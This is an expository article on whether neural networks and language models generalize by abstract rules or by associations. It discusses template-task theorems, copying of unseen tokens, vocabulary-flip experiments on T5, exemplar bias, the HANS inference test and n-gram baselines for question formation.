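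| | 1st: k | 2nd: b | 3rd: k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st: k | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2nd: b | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3rd: k | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The 1 in the top right corner shows that the first and third tokens match. Now rename *k* as *m* and *b* as *k*, so that the string becomes "m k m". X changes, but all nine products stay the same. This holds for any renaming, which only shuffles the columns of X. Shuffling columns amounts to multiplying X by a matrix P for which PPᵀ is the identity matrix I, so

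(XP)(XP)ᵀ = XPPᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

The table for "k b b" instead has a match between the second and third positions. XXᵀ therefore distinguishes ABA from ABB, but it contains no information about which tokens make up the string.

This is only approximately true when embeddings replace a localist code. The embeddings [0.9, 0.1] and [0.7, 0.2] have an inner product of 0.65, which is higher than the second's inner product with itself, 0.53, so comparing inner products would wrongly count the two as a match. Such errors are much less likely with random vectors of hundreds of numbers, because the inner product of two different ones is usually close to zero relative to their lengths.

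Attention computes a similar table. It scores each pair of positions before bringing in information from other positions. If we ignore positional information, the scores are XWXᵀ, where W is a learned matrix. When W is the identity matrix, the scores are XXᵀ.

### Templates and a theorem

Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, turned this into a theory of when transformers generalize to unseen tokens in template tasks. A template is a string that can contain wildcards, written as Greek letters, alongside ordinary tokens. A substitution replaces each wildcard with a token, using different tokens for different wildcards and none that the template already contains. The template "ααβST" matches "QQRST" but not "QQQST", where α and β would both be Q, or "QQSST", where β would be S.

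A template task assigns a label to each template. The simplest labels "αα" as +1 and "αβ" as −1. The training data might be AA and BB, labelled +1, and AB and BA, labelled −1. A network that has learned the task must answer +1 for CC and −1 for CD. The repetition task with three letters is also a template task, with "ααα", "ααβ", "αβα" and "αββ" in one class and "αβγ" in the other. Some puzzles from intelligence tests are template tasks too, and one of them needs 144 templates.

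The theorem covers any finite set of templates, provided that no string matches two of them. It states that a wide enough transformer with one layer can learn the task. Let x be a string that matches template z, even one made entirely of unseen tokens. Let f\*(z) be the correct label and f̂(x) the network's prediction. Then

|f̂(x) − f\*(z)| ≤ C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

with a probability of at least 1 − δ − e^(−cn), where c and C are constants that do not depend on n or ρ.

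Here n is the number of training examples. The first term allows for random errors in the training labels, and quadrupling the number of examples halves it. The second term depends on the diversity of the tokens, ρ, which is 1 divided by the highest probability, across all templates, that a given token replaces at least one wildcard. With ten equally common letters, a given letter appears in a tenth of the "αα" strings and a fifth of the "αβ" strings, so ρ is 5. With 1,000 letters, ρ is 500 and the second term is a tenth as large. Even a million examples made from the same ten letters would not reduce the second term. The error bound approaches zero only if both n and ρ keep growing.

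### A weighted comparison with stored examples

In their proof, Boix-Adserà and colleagues train only the last layer. The embeddings, the attention weights and everything else keep their random starting values. As the network's width grows without limit, this training gives the same predictions as kernel regression, an older statistical method. A kernel K is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The prediction is

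f̂(x) = yᵀ(K̂ + λI)⁻¹k(x)

The vector k(x) lists the similarity of the new string to each training string, K̂ contains the similarities among the training strings, and y contains their labels. The number λ limits how closely the method fits individual examples. Multiplied out, the formula is a weighted sum:

f̂(x) = w₁K(x₁, x) + w₂K(x₂, x) + … + wₙK(xₙ, x)

The network thus compares the new string with every stored example. This can help with CC, even though it shares no letter with AA or AB, because the random attention weights give each position a score that depends mainly on its token. Two positions with the same token get nearly the same score, whatever the token is, so attention divides almost evenly between them. When the tokens differ, their scores are unrelated, and attention usually favors one. CC therefore resembles AA more than AB in how attention is divided between its two positions.

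Some invented numbers show how the sum works. Suppose that two strings without a common letter have a similarity of 0.6 if they match the same template and 0.4 if they do not. Regression could then arrive at this predictor:

5 × (average similarity to stored "αα" strings) − 5 × (average similarity to stored "αβ" strings)

The calculation gives 5 × 0.6 − 5 × 0.4 = 1 for CC and 5 × 0.4 − 5 × 0.6 = −1 for CD. Both answers are correct, and they would be the same for any other new letters. Diversity matters because the calculation becomes less reliable when strings often share letters, which changes their similarity for reasons unrelated to the template.

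Boix-Adserà and colleagues confirmed experimentally that a transformer can generalize to new tokens when only its last layer is trained. It needed more examples, and more passes through them, than a transformer with every layer trained. The proof therefore describes one way to generalize, and a fully trained transformer may have learned a better one.

### More data does not help a fully connected network

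Boix-Adserà and colleagues also proved that fully connected networks with a localist code fail on unseen tokens, however much training data they get. *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (Tupper and Shahriari, 2016) had already explained why. Suppose a learner is told that AA and CC are words of a language and that GA is not, and never encounters Y or Z. People would presumably guess that YY is a word and YZ is not. But a network with a localist code has one input unit for Y in first position and another for Y in second position, and nothing in the code marks them as the same letter. If the second-position units for Y and Z were swapped, the training data would stay the same, because neither letter occurs in it. The learning algorithm treats the two units alike, so on average it must give YY and YZ the same score.

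Tupper and Shahriari trained networks on the 24 words from AA to XX and on 48 words with two different letters. Averaged over 40 runs, AA scored close to 1, while YY and ZZ scored only about 0.3, much like YZ and ZY. Networks with two or three hidden layers did no better than those with one. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020), which presents a later version of the argument, emphasizes that the argument depends on the algorithm, the data and how the inputs are encoded. With richer data, fewer letters could be swapped without affecting what the network learns.

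The version by Boix-Adserà and colleagues applies to the usual training methods and any number of training steps. If the labels are +1 and −1, then for at least one string of unseen tokens the average squared error is 1 or more, no better than always answering 0. Training does not find the weights that solve the task, although they exist. The kernel of such a network has the same problem, because the similarity it assigns depends only on how many positions hold the same token in both strings. CC matches neither AA nor AB in any position, so no weighting of the stored examples can determine whether it should get AA's label or AB's.

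The proof does not apply if each token has one random vector that the network receives in either place. YY then contains the same numbers twice, and YZ does not. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, showed that four hidden units are enough to exploit this. If s₁ and s₂ are the sums of the numbers in the two vectors, their hand-built network computes

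f = |s₁ + s₂| − g|s₁ − s₂|

and answers "same" if f is positive. Let g be 10. If both vectors are the same and sum to 0.3, f is 0.6. If they differ and sum to 0.3 and 0.5, f is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2. The network errs when two different vectors happen to have nearly equal sums, but for random vectors it detects about 94 percent of differences.

Tong and Pehlevan then varied how much training changes the hidden layer. When it changed a great deal, the weights came to resemble the hand-built solution. In this case, their formula predicts about 97 percent accuracy on new tokens after training on only five, regardless of the vectors' length, and simulations closely matched the prediction. When the hidden layer hardly changed, the network could still learn the task, but the number of training tokens it needed could grow with the square of the vectors' length. It had to rely on statistical differences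 between "same" and "different" pairs. For example, the sum of all the numbers in a pair varies more widely when the two vectors are identical than when they are independent, so an extreme sum is a sign of "same". Both networks can pass a test with new tokens, although only the first compares the vectors.

### Copying is harder than comparing

XXᵀ shows that the first and third tokens of a string match, but not what they are. This is enough to choose a label, but not to output the repeated token, as a language model often must. Boix-Adserà and colleagues studied the simplest such task, the template "α" with the label "α". The network learns to answer A with A, B with B and C with C, and must then answer D with D.

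They proved that an attention-only transformer fails to generalize in this way when its embeddings are very large. The proof covers the start of training, when the error on A, B and C begins to fall but the error on D does not. In their experiments, performance on unseen tokens also got worse as the embeddings grew.

A network trained to copy some tokens can fail to copy new ones. Suppose tokens A, B and D have the embeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Training on A and B can produce a matrix that maps (p, q, r) to (p, q, 0), which copies A and B perfectly but turns D into (0, 0, 0). The network has in effect learned to map A to A and B to B, rather than to map any input to itself. Each training example strengthens copying only in the direction of its own embedding. In a large embedding, a new token's direction is nearly perpendicular to all the others, so training on them barely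 helps the network copy it.

The remedy is to add b times the identity matrix, where b is a single trainable number. The new matrix also maps (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0, b). Increasing b helps the network copy A and B, so training increases b, which also helps it copy D. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that with this change the error on the unseen token begins to fall. They made a similar change to the matrix W in the attention scores, adding the identity matrix multiplied by a number a to give more weight to XXᵀ. Each change adds one number per attention head (a transformer layer has several heads, which run in parallel).

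On template tasks, these changes cut the data needed about tenfold. They also helped GPT-2 with ordinary text. Adding 288 parameters to its 117 million reduced its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 64.00 to 60.46 on a small set of Wikipedia articles and from 16.83 to 16.40 on a larger one. Some heads of the standard pretrained GPT-2 already had matrices resembling the modified ones, which might explain why it learned to distinguish "αβα" from "αββ" better than a GPT-2 with random starting weights.

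The remedy for copying is not enough when several tokens are new. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained ten-layer transformers on logic problems such as "If A then B. A. Is B true?", which the networks solved by writing out the steps. With a version of the copying change and 9,600 different names in training, a network could handle one unseen name. It failed when all the names were unseen, however diverse the training.

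Part of the reason is that the vectors of unseen tokens become nearly identical during training. These transformers use the same vector to read a token and to output it. Lazić and colleagues proved, for a simpler learning algorithm than the one they used in practice, that the distance between the vectors of two unseen tokens changes at each step by at most the factor

1 − ηλ + ηr²p

Here η is the size of the learning steps, λ is the strength of a standard penalty that shrinks all weights, r is the maximum length of the vector that the network compares with the tokens' vectors, and p is the highest probability the network gives either token on the training examples. A network that has learned its training data almost never predicts these tokens, so p is close to zero and the distance shrinks. If ηλ were 0.001 and p were negligible, at most 37 percent of the distance would remain after 1,000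 steps.

If the vectors merged completely, "k b k" would have the same table of products as "k k k". Keeping all embeddings at their random starting values prevented the merging, and the networks then generalized to problems in which every name was new. In one variant, however, the networks with the copying change mostly succeeded even though the unseen tokens had similar vectors, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means the same direction). Lazić and colleagues think attention was precise enough to distinguish them.

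The problem also occurs outside such experiments. Google's Gemma 3 models have 99 tokens that their developers deliberately left unused. In the smallest model, these tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the largest, the figures were 0.24 and 0.01. When Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model on logic problems, it took about 5,000 steps to reach 90 percent accuracy when the names were unused tokens, and fewer than 500 when they were letters or adjectives.

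### Is the successful predictor associative?

There is a good case that the predictor in the theorem works by similarity rather than by a rule. It keeps its training examples, measures how much a new string resembles each of them, and adds up the results. This fits Hahn and Chater's description of similarity to stored cases. It also avoids the problem they identify, in which the similarity measure merely restates the rule's answer, because the random weights determine that measure (the kernel) before training. Training only adds links from existing features to an output. No part of the network stores an instruction such as "if the tokens match, answer +1".

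The case for a rule is that the network uses one operation for all letters, as an abstract rule would, instead of a separate link for each. CC is close to AA because both contain a repetition, not because C resembles A. With enough varied examples, the prediction depends only on the template, so renaming the tokens makes no difference.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* supports this answer by arguing that a trained network implements an algorithm for the pairs-of-pairs task. The argument holds only if researchers first re-express the activity of the network's units in new coordinates, because each judgment of sameness is spread over many units. The paper also quotes the psychologist Karl Lashley, who wrote in 1948 that using symbols depends on recognizing similarity, and not the reverse. On this view, a network carries out a rule about sameness by comparing vectors,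 much as a computer does by comparing voltages.

The comparison itself has a stronger claim to being a rule, because the architecture applies it to every token in the same way. But the network learns from its examples to link a pattern of matches to a label, and that link could well be called an association. The predictor also can't do everything a rule over variables could. It can detect that the first and third tokens match, but it can't output the token that fills both places, and it may confuse unseen tokens whose vectors have become nearly identical.

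## Tests in which the association and the rule give opposite answers

A network may handle new letters just by comparing vectors, so its success with them is weak evidence of a rule. A stricter test trains the network on examples for which the rule and a particular association both always give the right answer, then tests it on examples for which they give opposite answers. The network's errors on the test examples show which of the two it has learned.

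Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, used this design to test whether language models make verbs agree with their subjects. The models saw a few examples of past-tense sentences put into the present, such as "Her newt around your unicorn confused some quail". The verb becomes "confuses" whether it agrees with its subject, "newt", or with the noun just before it, "unicorn", because both are singular. The models then had to convert sentences like "The yak upon my ravens entertained her zebras", where the verb becomes "entertains" if it agrees with its subject, "yak", but "entertain" if it agrees with "ravens".

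Let s(x) be 1 if the rule gives the right answer for input x and 0 if it does not, and let p(x) be the same for the association. Then the design is

training: s(x) = 1 and p(x) = 1

test: s(x) = 1 and p(x) = 0

A network that uses only the rule scores 100 percent on both sets. A network that uses only the association scores 100 percent in training and 0 at test. If there are two possible answers, a network that has learned nothing scores about 50 percent, so a score far below that is a sign of the association and not of ignorance. Suppose a network uses the rule on a share r of the test items and the association on a share a, and guesses on the rest. Then

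accuracy = r + (1 − r − a)/2 = 1/2 + (r − a)/2

If the accuracy is 0.10, a exceeds r by 0.8, and the association must have produced at least 80 percent of the answers.

### Letters that change sides

Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues applied this design to a 220-million-parameter version of T5, a model from 2020. This version is tiny by today's standards, so their results are now of historical interest, but few experiments show the logic of the test so clearly.

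T5 was tested on four tasks. In the generation task, the input was "copy" or "reverse" followed by a series of letters, and T5 had to write out the letters in the same or the opposite order. The other three tasks, copy/reverse detection, palindrome detection and repetition detection, only required a label. In copy/reverse detection, "a b a b" gets 1 because its second half copies the first, and "a b b a" gets 0 because its second half reverses the first. In palindrome detection, "a b a" gets 1 and "a b b" gets 0.

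The 20 letters were split into two vocabularies, *a* to *j* and *k* to *t*. In the zero-shot vocabulary test, T5 was fine-tuned on strings from *a* to *j* and then tested on the same task with *k* to *t*. In the vocabulary flip, each class had its own letters during fine-tuning, and the two classes swapped letters at test.

In repetition detection, the fine-tuning data linked the early letters to 1 and the late ones to 0. For "k m k", the rule gives 1 because *k* occurs twice, but the association gives 0 because *k* and *m* are late letters. For "a b c", the rule gives 0 and the association gives 1. In the generation task, T5 had only copied early letters and only reversed late ones. Given "copy k m", it should write "k m", but the association between late letters and reversal gives "m k".

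In some versions, Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues gave 1 or 10 percent of the 8,000 fine-tuning strings the other class's letters, so that about 80 or 800 strings contradicted the association. The table gives T5's accuracy on 10,000 test strings.

| Task | Correct answer | New letters | Flip, no counterexamples | Flip, 1% | Flip, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Copy | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
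| Generation | Reversal | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Copy/reverse detection | Copy | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copy/reverse detection | Reversal | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Palindrome detection | Palindrome | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Palindrome detection | Not a palindrome | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| Repetition detection | Repetition | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Repetition detection | No repetition | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

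T5 scored between 0.88 and 1.00 on new letters. After the flip without counterexamples, it scored between 0.00 and 0.10 on the three labelling tasks. It must have followed the letters, because always giving the same label would have produced a perfect score for one of the two classes.

The same kind of model can produce both results, even though they seem contradictory. T5 started from the same pretrained weights each time, and only the fine-tuning data differed. In the zero-shot test, both classes used the letters *a* to *j*, so T5 couldn't tell them apart by the letters alone and had to learn something about how the letters were arranged. In the flip, a single letter was enough to identify the class. Once a network has learned to identify the class from that letter, its training error is close to zero, so the learning algorithm hardly changes the weights after that and the network never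 learns about the arrangement.

This explanation does not depend on whether T5 learned an abstract rule about the arrangement in the zero-shot test or learned to compare vectors number by number. Either way, T5 would do well on new letters and fail the flip whenever the letters offered an easier solution.

### Why 800 counterexamples were not enough

With 10 percent of counterexamples, T5 scored at least 0.90 on every task except repetition detection, where it stayed at 0.30 or below. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of the task. T5 can recognize a palindrome by comparing fixed positions, such as the first and the last, but a repetition can occur anywhere. A string of ten letters therefore has 45 pairs of positions to check for a repetition, compared with five for a palindrome. The researchers had no explanation for why palindrome detection needed more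 counterexamples than copy/reverse detection.

The training scores support the view that T5 simply kept to the association. With 10 percent of counterexamples, a network that relies on letters alone gets 90 percent of its training strings right. On repetition detection, T5 scored 0.93 in training for strings with a repetition and 0.91 for strings without one. If it got every ordinary string right and did as well on the counterexamples as it later did at test, its training scores should have been

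0.9 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.93

0.9 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.91

The match is exact, so T5 had evidently not even memorized the counterexamples. But on palindrome detection, its training scores with 10 percent of counterexamples were 1.00 and 0.98, which it could not have reached using the letters alone.

The difficulty of the task can't be the whole explanation, because T5 learned to detect repetitions when the letters gave no clue, and then scored 0.96 and 1.00 on new letters. When the letters did give a clue, the association already removed most of the error, and 800 strings were apparently too few for the learning algorithm to learn to detect repetitions in 20 passes through the data. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues chose the version of the network with the lowest error on 2,000 further strings, but this did not help. T5's scores on those strings were the same as in training, which suggests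 that the strings had the same bias as the training data.

### The network as a processor

The generation task is an exception, because T5 followed the instruction on about three quarters of the flipped strings even though its training data contained no counterexamples. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that T5 managed this because it could use its input and output as an external memory.

T5 writes its output one token at a time. To copy "k m", it can attend to the first position and write *k*, then attend to the second and write *m*. To reverse the string, it can start from the other end. A position works like an address in a computer's memory, because attention can go there whatever letter it contains. Attending to a position then reads from memory and producing a letter writes to it, and T5 can also read what it has already written. On this view, T5 is the processor in a larger system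 whose memory is the text. That system would have the separate memory that Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues require of symbolic systems, even if the network alone did not. A labelling task has only one output step, so the network must do all the computation internally.

The proposal fits the better scores on the generation task, but it was designed to explain them, so they are not an independent test of it. Other results in the table count against it. On new letters, T5 did nearly as well at labelling as at generating, although labelling offers no external memory for intermediate results. Just 80 counterexamples also raised T5's scores on copy/reverse detection from 0.00 to 0.94 and 1.00 without adding any memory.

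T5 might also have done better at generation for simpler reasons, even if external memory made no difference. In the generation task, the word "copy" or "reverse" in the input specifies the operation, while in the labelling tasks T5 has to work out the class from the arrangement of the letters. The association is also less useful in generation. It replaces the whole computation in a labelling task, but in generation it can replace only the choice between copying and reversing, so T5 must still learn to do both.

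One way to separate these explanations would be to have T5 write out its comparisons before giving a label. This should help if the problem was a lack of memory. The transformers that Lazić and colleagues trained on logic problems wrote out their steps but still failed when all the names were new, so external memory is not sufficient for generalization.

Even if the proposal is right, only half of the process it describes is abstract. Attention can select a position regardless of which letter is there, but Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues assume that T5 learns to reproduce each letter separately, with help from pretraining. This second half resembles "map *a* to *a* and *b* to *b*", which they give as an example of a rule that is not abstract.

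### Easy features and stored examples

A network can fail the vocabulary flip because letters are easier for it to learn than arrangements, or because it tends to use every feature its training examples share, including irrelevant ones. In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) used a method from cognitive psychology to measure the two tendencies separately.

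One illustration uses colored shapes with invented names. Green objects are called "dax" and purple ones "fep", regardless of shape. Different learners see different training objects, but all must then name a green circle.

| Condition | Training objects | What a green circle should be called |
|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | Dax by color, fep by shape |
| Zero-shot | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | Dax |
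| Partial exposure | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | Dax by the simplest rule, undecided by similarity |

In the cue-conflict condition, color and shape predict the name equally well, so the answer depends on which the learner picks up more readily. In the zero-shot condition, the circle is a new shape, and only its color appeared in training.

Partial exposure tests distinguish learners that use rules from learners that use similarity. Suppose a learner sees a green diamond called a "dax", and a purple diamond and a purple circle each called a "fep", and must then name a green circle. Color alone explains the names, but shape alone doesn't, because diamonds have had both names. A learner that looks for the simplest rule will therefore answer "dax". A learner that compares the green circle with stored examples has evidence for both names, because the green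 circle shares its color with the dax and its shape with one of the feps. The purple diamond doesn't affect this comparison, since it shares neither color nor shape with the green circle.

Dasgupta and colleagues define two measures, both using accuracy on the combination that was missing from training:

feature-level bias = accuracy after cue conflict − 0.5

exemplar bias = accuracy after zero-shot training − accuracy after partial exposure

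A feature-level bias of 0.5 means the learner always uses the relevant feature, and −0.5 means it always uses the irrelevant one. An exemplar bias of 0 indicates a rule, and higher values indicate more reliance on similarity to examples.

By these definitions, the vocabulary flip without counterexamples is a cue-conflict test. On it, T5 showed a feature-level bias toward the letters of −0.5 on copy/reverse detection and about −0.4 on repetition detection. The test did not measure exemplar bias, which would have required training T5 on repetitions made only of early letters and on non-repeating strings made of either kind, then testing it on repetitions of late letters. Mixing in counterexamples is not equivalent, because it puts the tested combinations into the training data.

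Dasgupta and colleagues first tried their measure of exemplar bias on models whose behavior they knew in advance, using points on a plane. A linear classifier, which can only draw a straight boundary, had an exemplar bias of zero. A Gaussian process, which predicts from similarity to stored points, had a large one. Small neural networks were in between, and a network with 16 hidden units had a larger exemplar bias than one with two.

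They then trained a small recurrent network to tell positive from negative film reviews, with the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. "Film" is about equally common in both kinds of review, so they selected training data to vary how often it appeared in each. When every review of one kind contained the word and no review of the other kind did, accuracy on the missing combination was 19.7 percent. When no training review contained it, accuracy was 84 percent. When half of the reviews of one kind and none of the other contained it, accuracy was 30.1 percent. The exemplar bias was 0.84 − 0.301, or about 0.54. The network did far worse when some training reviews contained the word than when none did, even though it could have classified the reviews correctly by ignoring the word.

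Some of that 0.54 may have a cause other than reliance on examples. A learner that is merely undecided should score 50 percent, not 30. The network also found "film" easier to learn than sentiment, which probably lowered its score further. Experiments with photographs of faces support this. Across six pairs of features, such as "male" and "blond hair", exemplar bias was larger when the irrelevant feature was easier to learn. But some bias remained when neither feature was easier, so it is at least partly separate from the preference for easier features.

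Blond men are rare in the collection used for the face experiments. One network trained to recognize men identified blond men correctly 60 percent of the time when its training data included blond women but no blond men. When Dasgupta and colleagues removed the blond women as well, accuracy on blond men rose to 75 percent.

Partial exposure creates a correlation of 0.58 between the irrelevant feature and the answer, and the networks might merely be responding to it. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore trained networks on other data with exactly the same correlation, and the drop in accuracy largely disappeared. This shows that the strength of the correlation does not determine the result. However, it is weaker evidence for a reliance on examples than it seems, because the new training data included some cases of the tested combination, and a learner that stores examples would also benefit from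 these.

"Rule" has a narrower meaning in this protocol than in the dispute about T5. "Green things are daxes" is a rule for Dasgupta and colleagues because it uses few features, much as Hahn and Chater's rules leave out irrelevant details. But it refers to a particular color, so it is not an abstract rule like "output 1 if any letter occurs twice". A network with no exemplar bias could still have learned only a link between one feature and one answer.

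### Sentences that share their words

Opposite-answer tests also exist for ordinary language, and the best known concerns natural language inference, the task of determining whether one sentence implies another. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were using heuristics based on shared words. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but a model could get this right just by checking that every word of the second sentence occurs in the first.

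The HANS test set contains 30,000 sentence pairs and targets three such heuristics. Under the first, a sentence implies any other sentence made up only of its words. Under the second, it implies any unbroken run of its words, and under the third, any complete phrase or clause within it. In half of the pairs, the first sentence does imply the second. In the other half it doesn't, so the heuristic gives the wrong answer. For each heuristic, the table shows an example where it fails and the accuracy of BERT, a leading language model at the time. BERT had been fine-tuned on MNLI, a standard collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs.

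| Heuristic | First sentence | Does not imply | BERT, heuristic right | BERT, heuristic wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| Run of words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| Complete clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

BERT scored 84 percent on MNLI's own test set, which did not reveal the problem. When the subject and object changed places, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", BERT always wrongly predicted that the first sentence implied the second. Three older models did about as badly on HANS overall. People also found HANS harder than MNLI, but unlike the models, they did about equally well whether or not the implication held. Paid volunteers scored 75 percent when it held and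 77 percent when it did not, and three linguists averaged 97 percent overall.

Training on MNLI itself favors the heuristics. The dataset contains 2,158 pairs that fit the shared-words heuristic and 261 that contradict it, so counterexamples make up about 11 percent, close to the largest share in the T5 experiments. Even this share overstates the evidence against the heuristic, because 133 of the counterexamples have a negation in the first sentence only, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can answer those correctly by using another association, between an unmatched negation and the answer "contradiction".

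Unlike the vocabulary flip, HANS tests three heuristics that always give the answer "yes, it follows", so a model that relies on them gets half of HANS right. A model that said yes to everything would get the same score. BERT does not do this, since it scores well on MNLI, where most pairs are not implications. An overall HANS score is still hard to interpret, so the scores need to be reported separately for pairs where the correct answer is yes and pairs where it is no.

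### How later models score

BERT still fails HANS when researchers repeat the experiment. *UNMASK* (2026) reports a score of 52.4 percent overall, but only 9.5 percent on pairs where the shared-words heuristic is wrong. Newer models can acquire the same weakness from fine-tuning. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), LLaMA and Qwen models fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI scored 39.2 and 45.1 percent on pairs where the first sentence does not imply the second. A new training method raised these scores to 47.5 and 50.3 percent.

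Large models that learn the task from a prompt, without fine-tuning, have done better. Mueller and colleagues gave ten of them eight examples from MNLI. GPT-4 scored 97 percent when the implication held and 64 percent when it did not. Llama 2 scored 94 and 68 percent, and Google's Flan-PaLM scored 100 and 39 percent. Like BERT, these models scored higher when the implication held, but the gap was much smaller.

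Mueller and colleagues also had the models describe the structure of the sentences before answering. This is close to the experiment needed to test the external-memory proposal, since the models could write down intermediate results and read them again. However, eight of the ten models got worse on pairs without an implication. GPT-4 fell from 64 to 58 percent and Llama 2 from 68 to 51 percent, while CodeLlama rose from 69 to 79 percent. Writing out steps does not guarantee that a model will use the rule, at least with these prompts and models.

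By 2025, overall scores had risen further. In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, Honda and Oka (2025) measured 88 percent for GPT-4o, 87 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 73 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These models are long out of date. Small models can still score close to chance. Gemma 3 1B, for example, scored 52.3 percent in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026).

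A model can get a higher overall score without using grammar better. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) raised GPT-4o's score on HANS from 82 to 87 percent by adding diagrams of each sentence's meaning to the prompt. They traced the gain to the diagrams exaggerating small differences between the sentences, which made GPT-4o answer "no" more often. On MNLI, adding such diagrams lowered its score from 91 to 75 percent.

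Logic puzzles give clearer evidence that strong models can follow a rule against an association. "All roses need water, and all flowers need water, so all roses are flowers" is invalid, although its conclusion is true. A model that judges by plausibility will accept it, while one that follows the rules of logic will reject it. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) scored 14 models' answers against both standards. Six models were over 95 percent correct by logic. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was 99.5 percent correct by logic, while its answers matched plausibility only 51.6 percent of the time. The small Llama 3.2 3B matched plausibility more often than logic, by 14.5 percentage points.

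### A preference is not an inability

When a network follows the association in these tests, we learn which solution its training favored, but not whether it could have learned the rule. T5 learned to detect repetitions as soon as the letters stopped predicting the class. Min and colleagues mention that BERT's score on HANS improves significantly if fine-tuning continues beyond ten passes through the data instead of stopping at the usual three.

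McCoy and colleagues tested directly whether BERT could learn the rule by adding 30,000 pairs to the MNLI training data. The pairs had the same structures as those in HANS but used different sentences. BERT then scored 100 percent on every part of HANS. Failure shows that a network can't learn the rule only if the network fails even when no association fits its training data, as fully connected networks with a localist code do on unseen tokens.

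Perfect scores after such training could mean that BERT had only learned the templates behind the sentences. McCoy and colleagues therefore repeated the training several times, leaving out some sentence types each time, and tested BERT on those. BERT's accuracy rose from 0 to 100 percent on pairs in which subject and object change places, even though the added data contained no such pairs. On a separate set of short comparisons, such as one animal being nastier than another, its accuracy where the implication fails rose from 28 to 73 percent, but on longer ones it rose only from 26 to 33 percent.

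The added training made BERT worse at recognizing what passive sentences imply. BERT had correctly accepted that "The authors were supported by the tourists" implies "The tourists supported the authors". McCoy and colleagues left pairs of this kind out of the added data, which still contained passive sentences that did not imply the sentence paired with them. BERT's accuracy on the correct implications fell from 100 percent to 0, probably because it had learned to associate passive sentences with the answer "no".

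A network can therefore lose one association and learn another, but an opposite-answer test detects only the association it was built to oppose. Researchers have since estimated how well associations in general can perform, for example with n-gram models. Experiments from 2026 that reverse the roles of tokens also measure what happens inside the network.

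## Measuring how far a model without the rule can get

Another way to tell rules from associations is to measure how well a model performs without the rule. Researchers give the network's test to a baseline, a simple model known to lack the rule. Only the network's advantage over the baseline can count as evidence that it uses the rule. For example, if a network scores 92 percent on a grammar test, that is little evidence of grammar when a program that counts pairs of words scores 90 percent, but if the program scores 50 percent, which is chance, something other than counting word pairs must explain the network's score.

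A baseline provides evidence for the premise that a network would fail without the rule. It can't prove the premise, because a better association may exist. The best association has at least as high a chance of success as the baseline, which sets an upper limit on the likelihood ratio:

P(success given rule) / P(success given best association) ≤ P(success given rule) / P(success given baseline)

When a network outperforms a baseline that lacks the rule, the gap excludes only that baseline as an explanation, because a baseline built on a better association could narrow it. When the baseline does as well as the network, the rule is unnecessary for that test, though the network may still have it.

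### Choosing the right question by counting pairs of words

A dispute about how children learn to ask questions shows the power and limits of a baseline. To turn "The man who is hungry is ordering dinner" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front: "Is the man who is hungry ordering dinner?" Moving the first "is" gives the ungrammatical "Is the man who hungry is ordering dinner?" The correct rule moves the verb of the main clause, wherever it stands. But a rule that moves the first "is" works equally well for "The man is hungry", so a child can't tell from simple questions which rule is right.

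The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that a person might go through much of life without hearing a sentence that shows which verb to move to form a question. Yet children do not seem to go through a stage of moving the wrong one. He concluded that part of grammar must be innate. This is known as the poverty of the stimulus argument.

Reali and Christiansen (2003), in *Reappraising Poverty of Stimulus Argument*, tested whether simple word statistics could distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical questions of a kind missing from the training data. They trained n-gram models on 10,082 sentences that nine mothers had spoken to children between 13 and 21 months old. None was a yes-no question with a relative clause in its subject. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to the two versions in 100 pairs such as "Is the lady who is there eating?" and "Is the lady who there is eating?"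 The bigram model, which uses only the previous word, gave the grammatical version the higher probability in 95 pairs. The trigram model, which uses the previous two, did so in 92.

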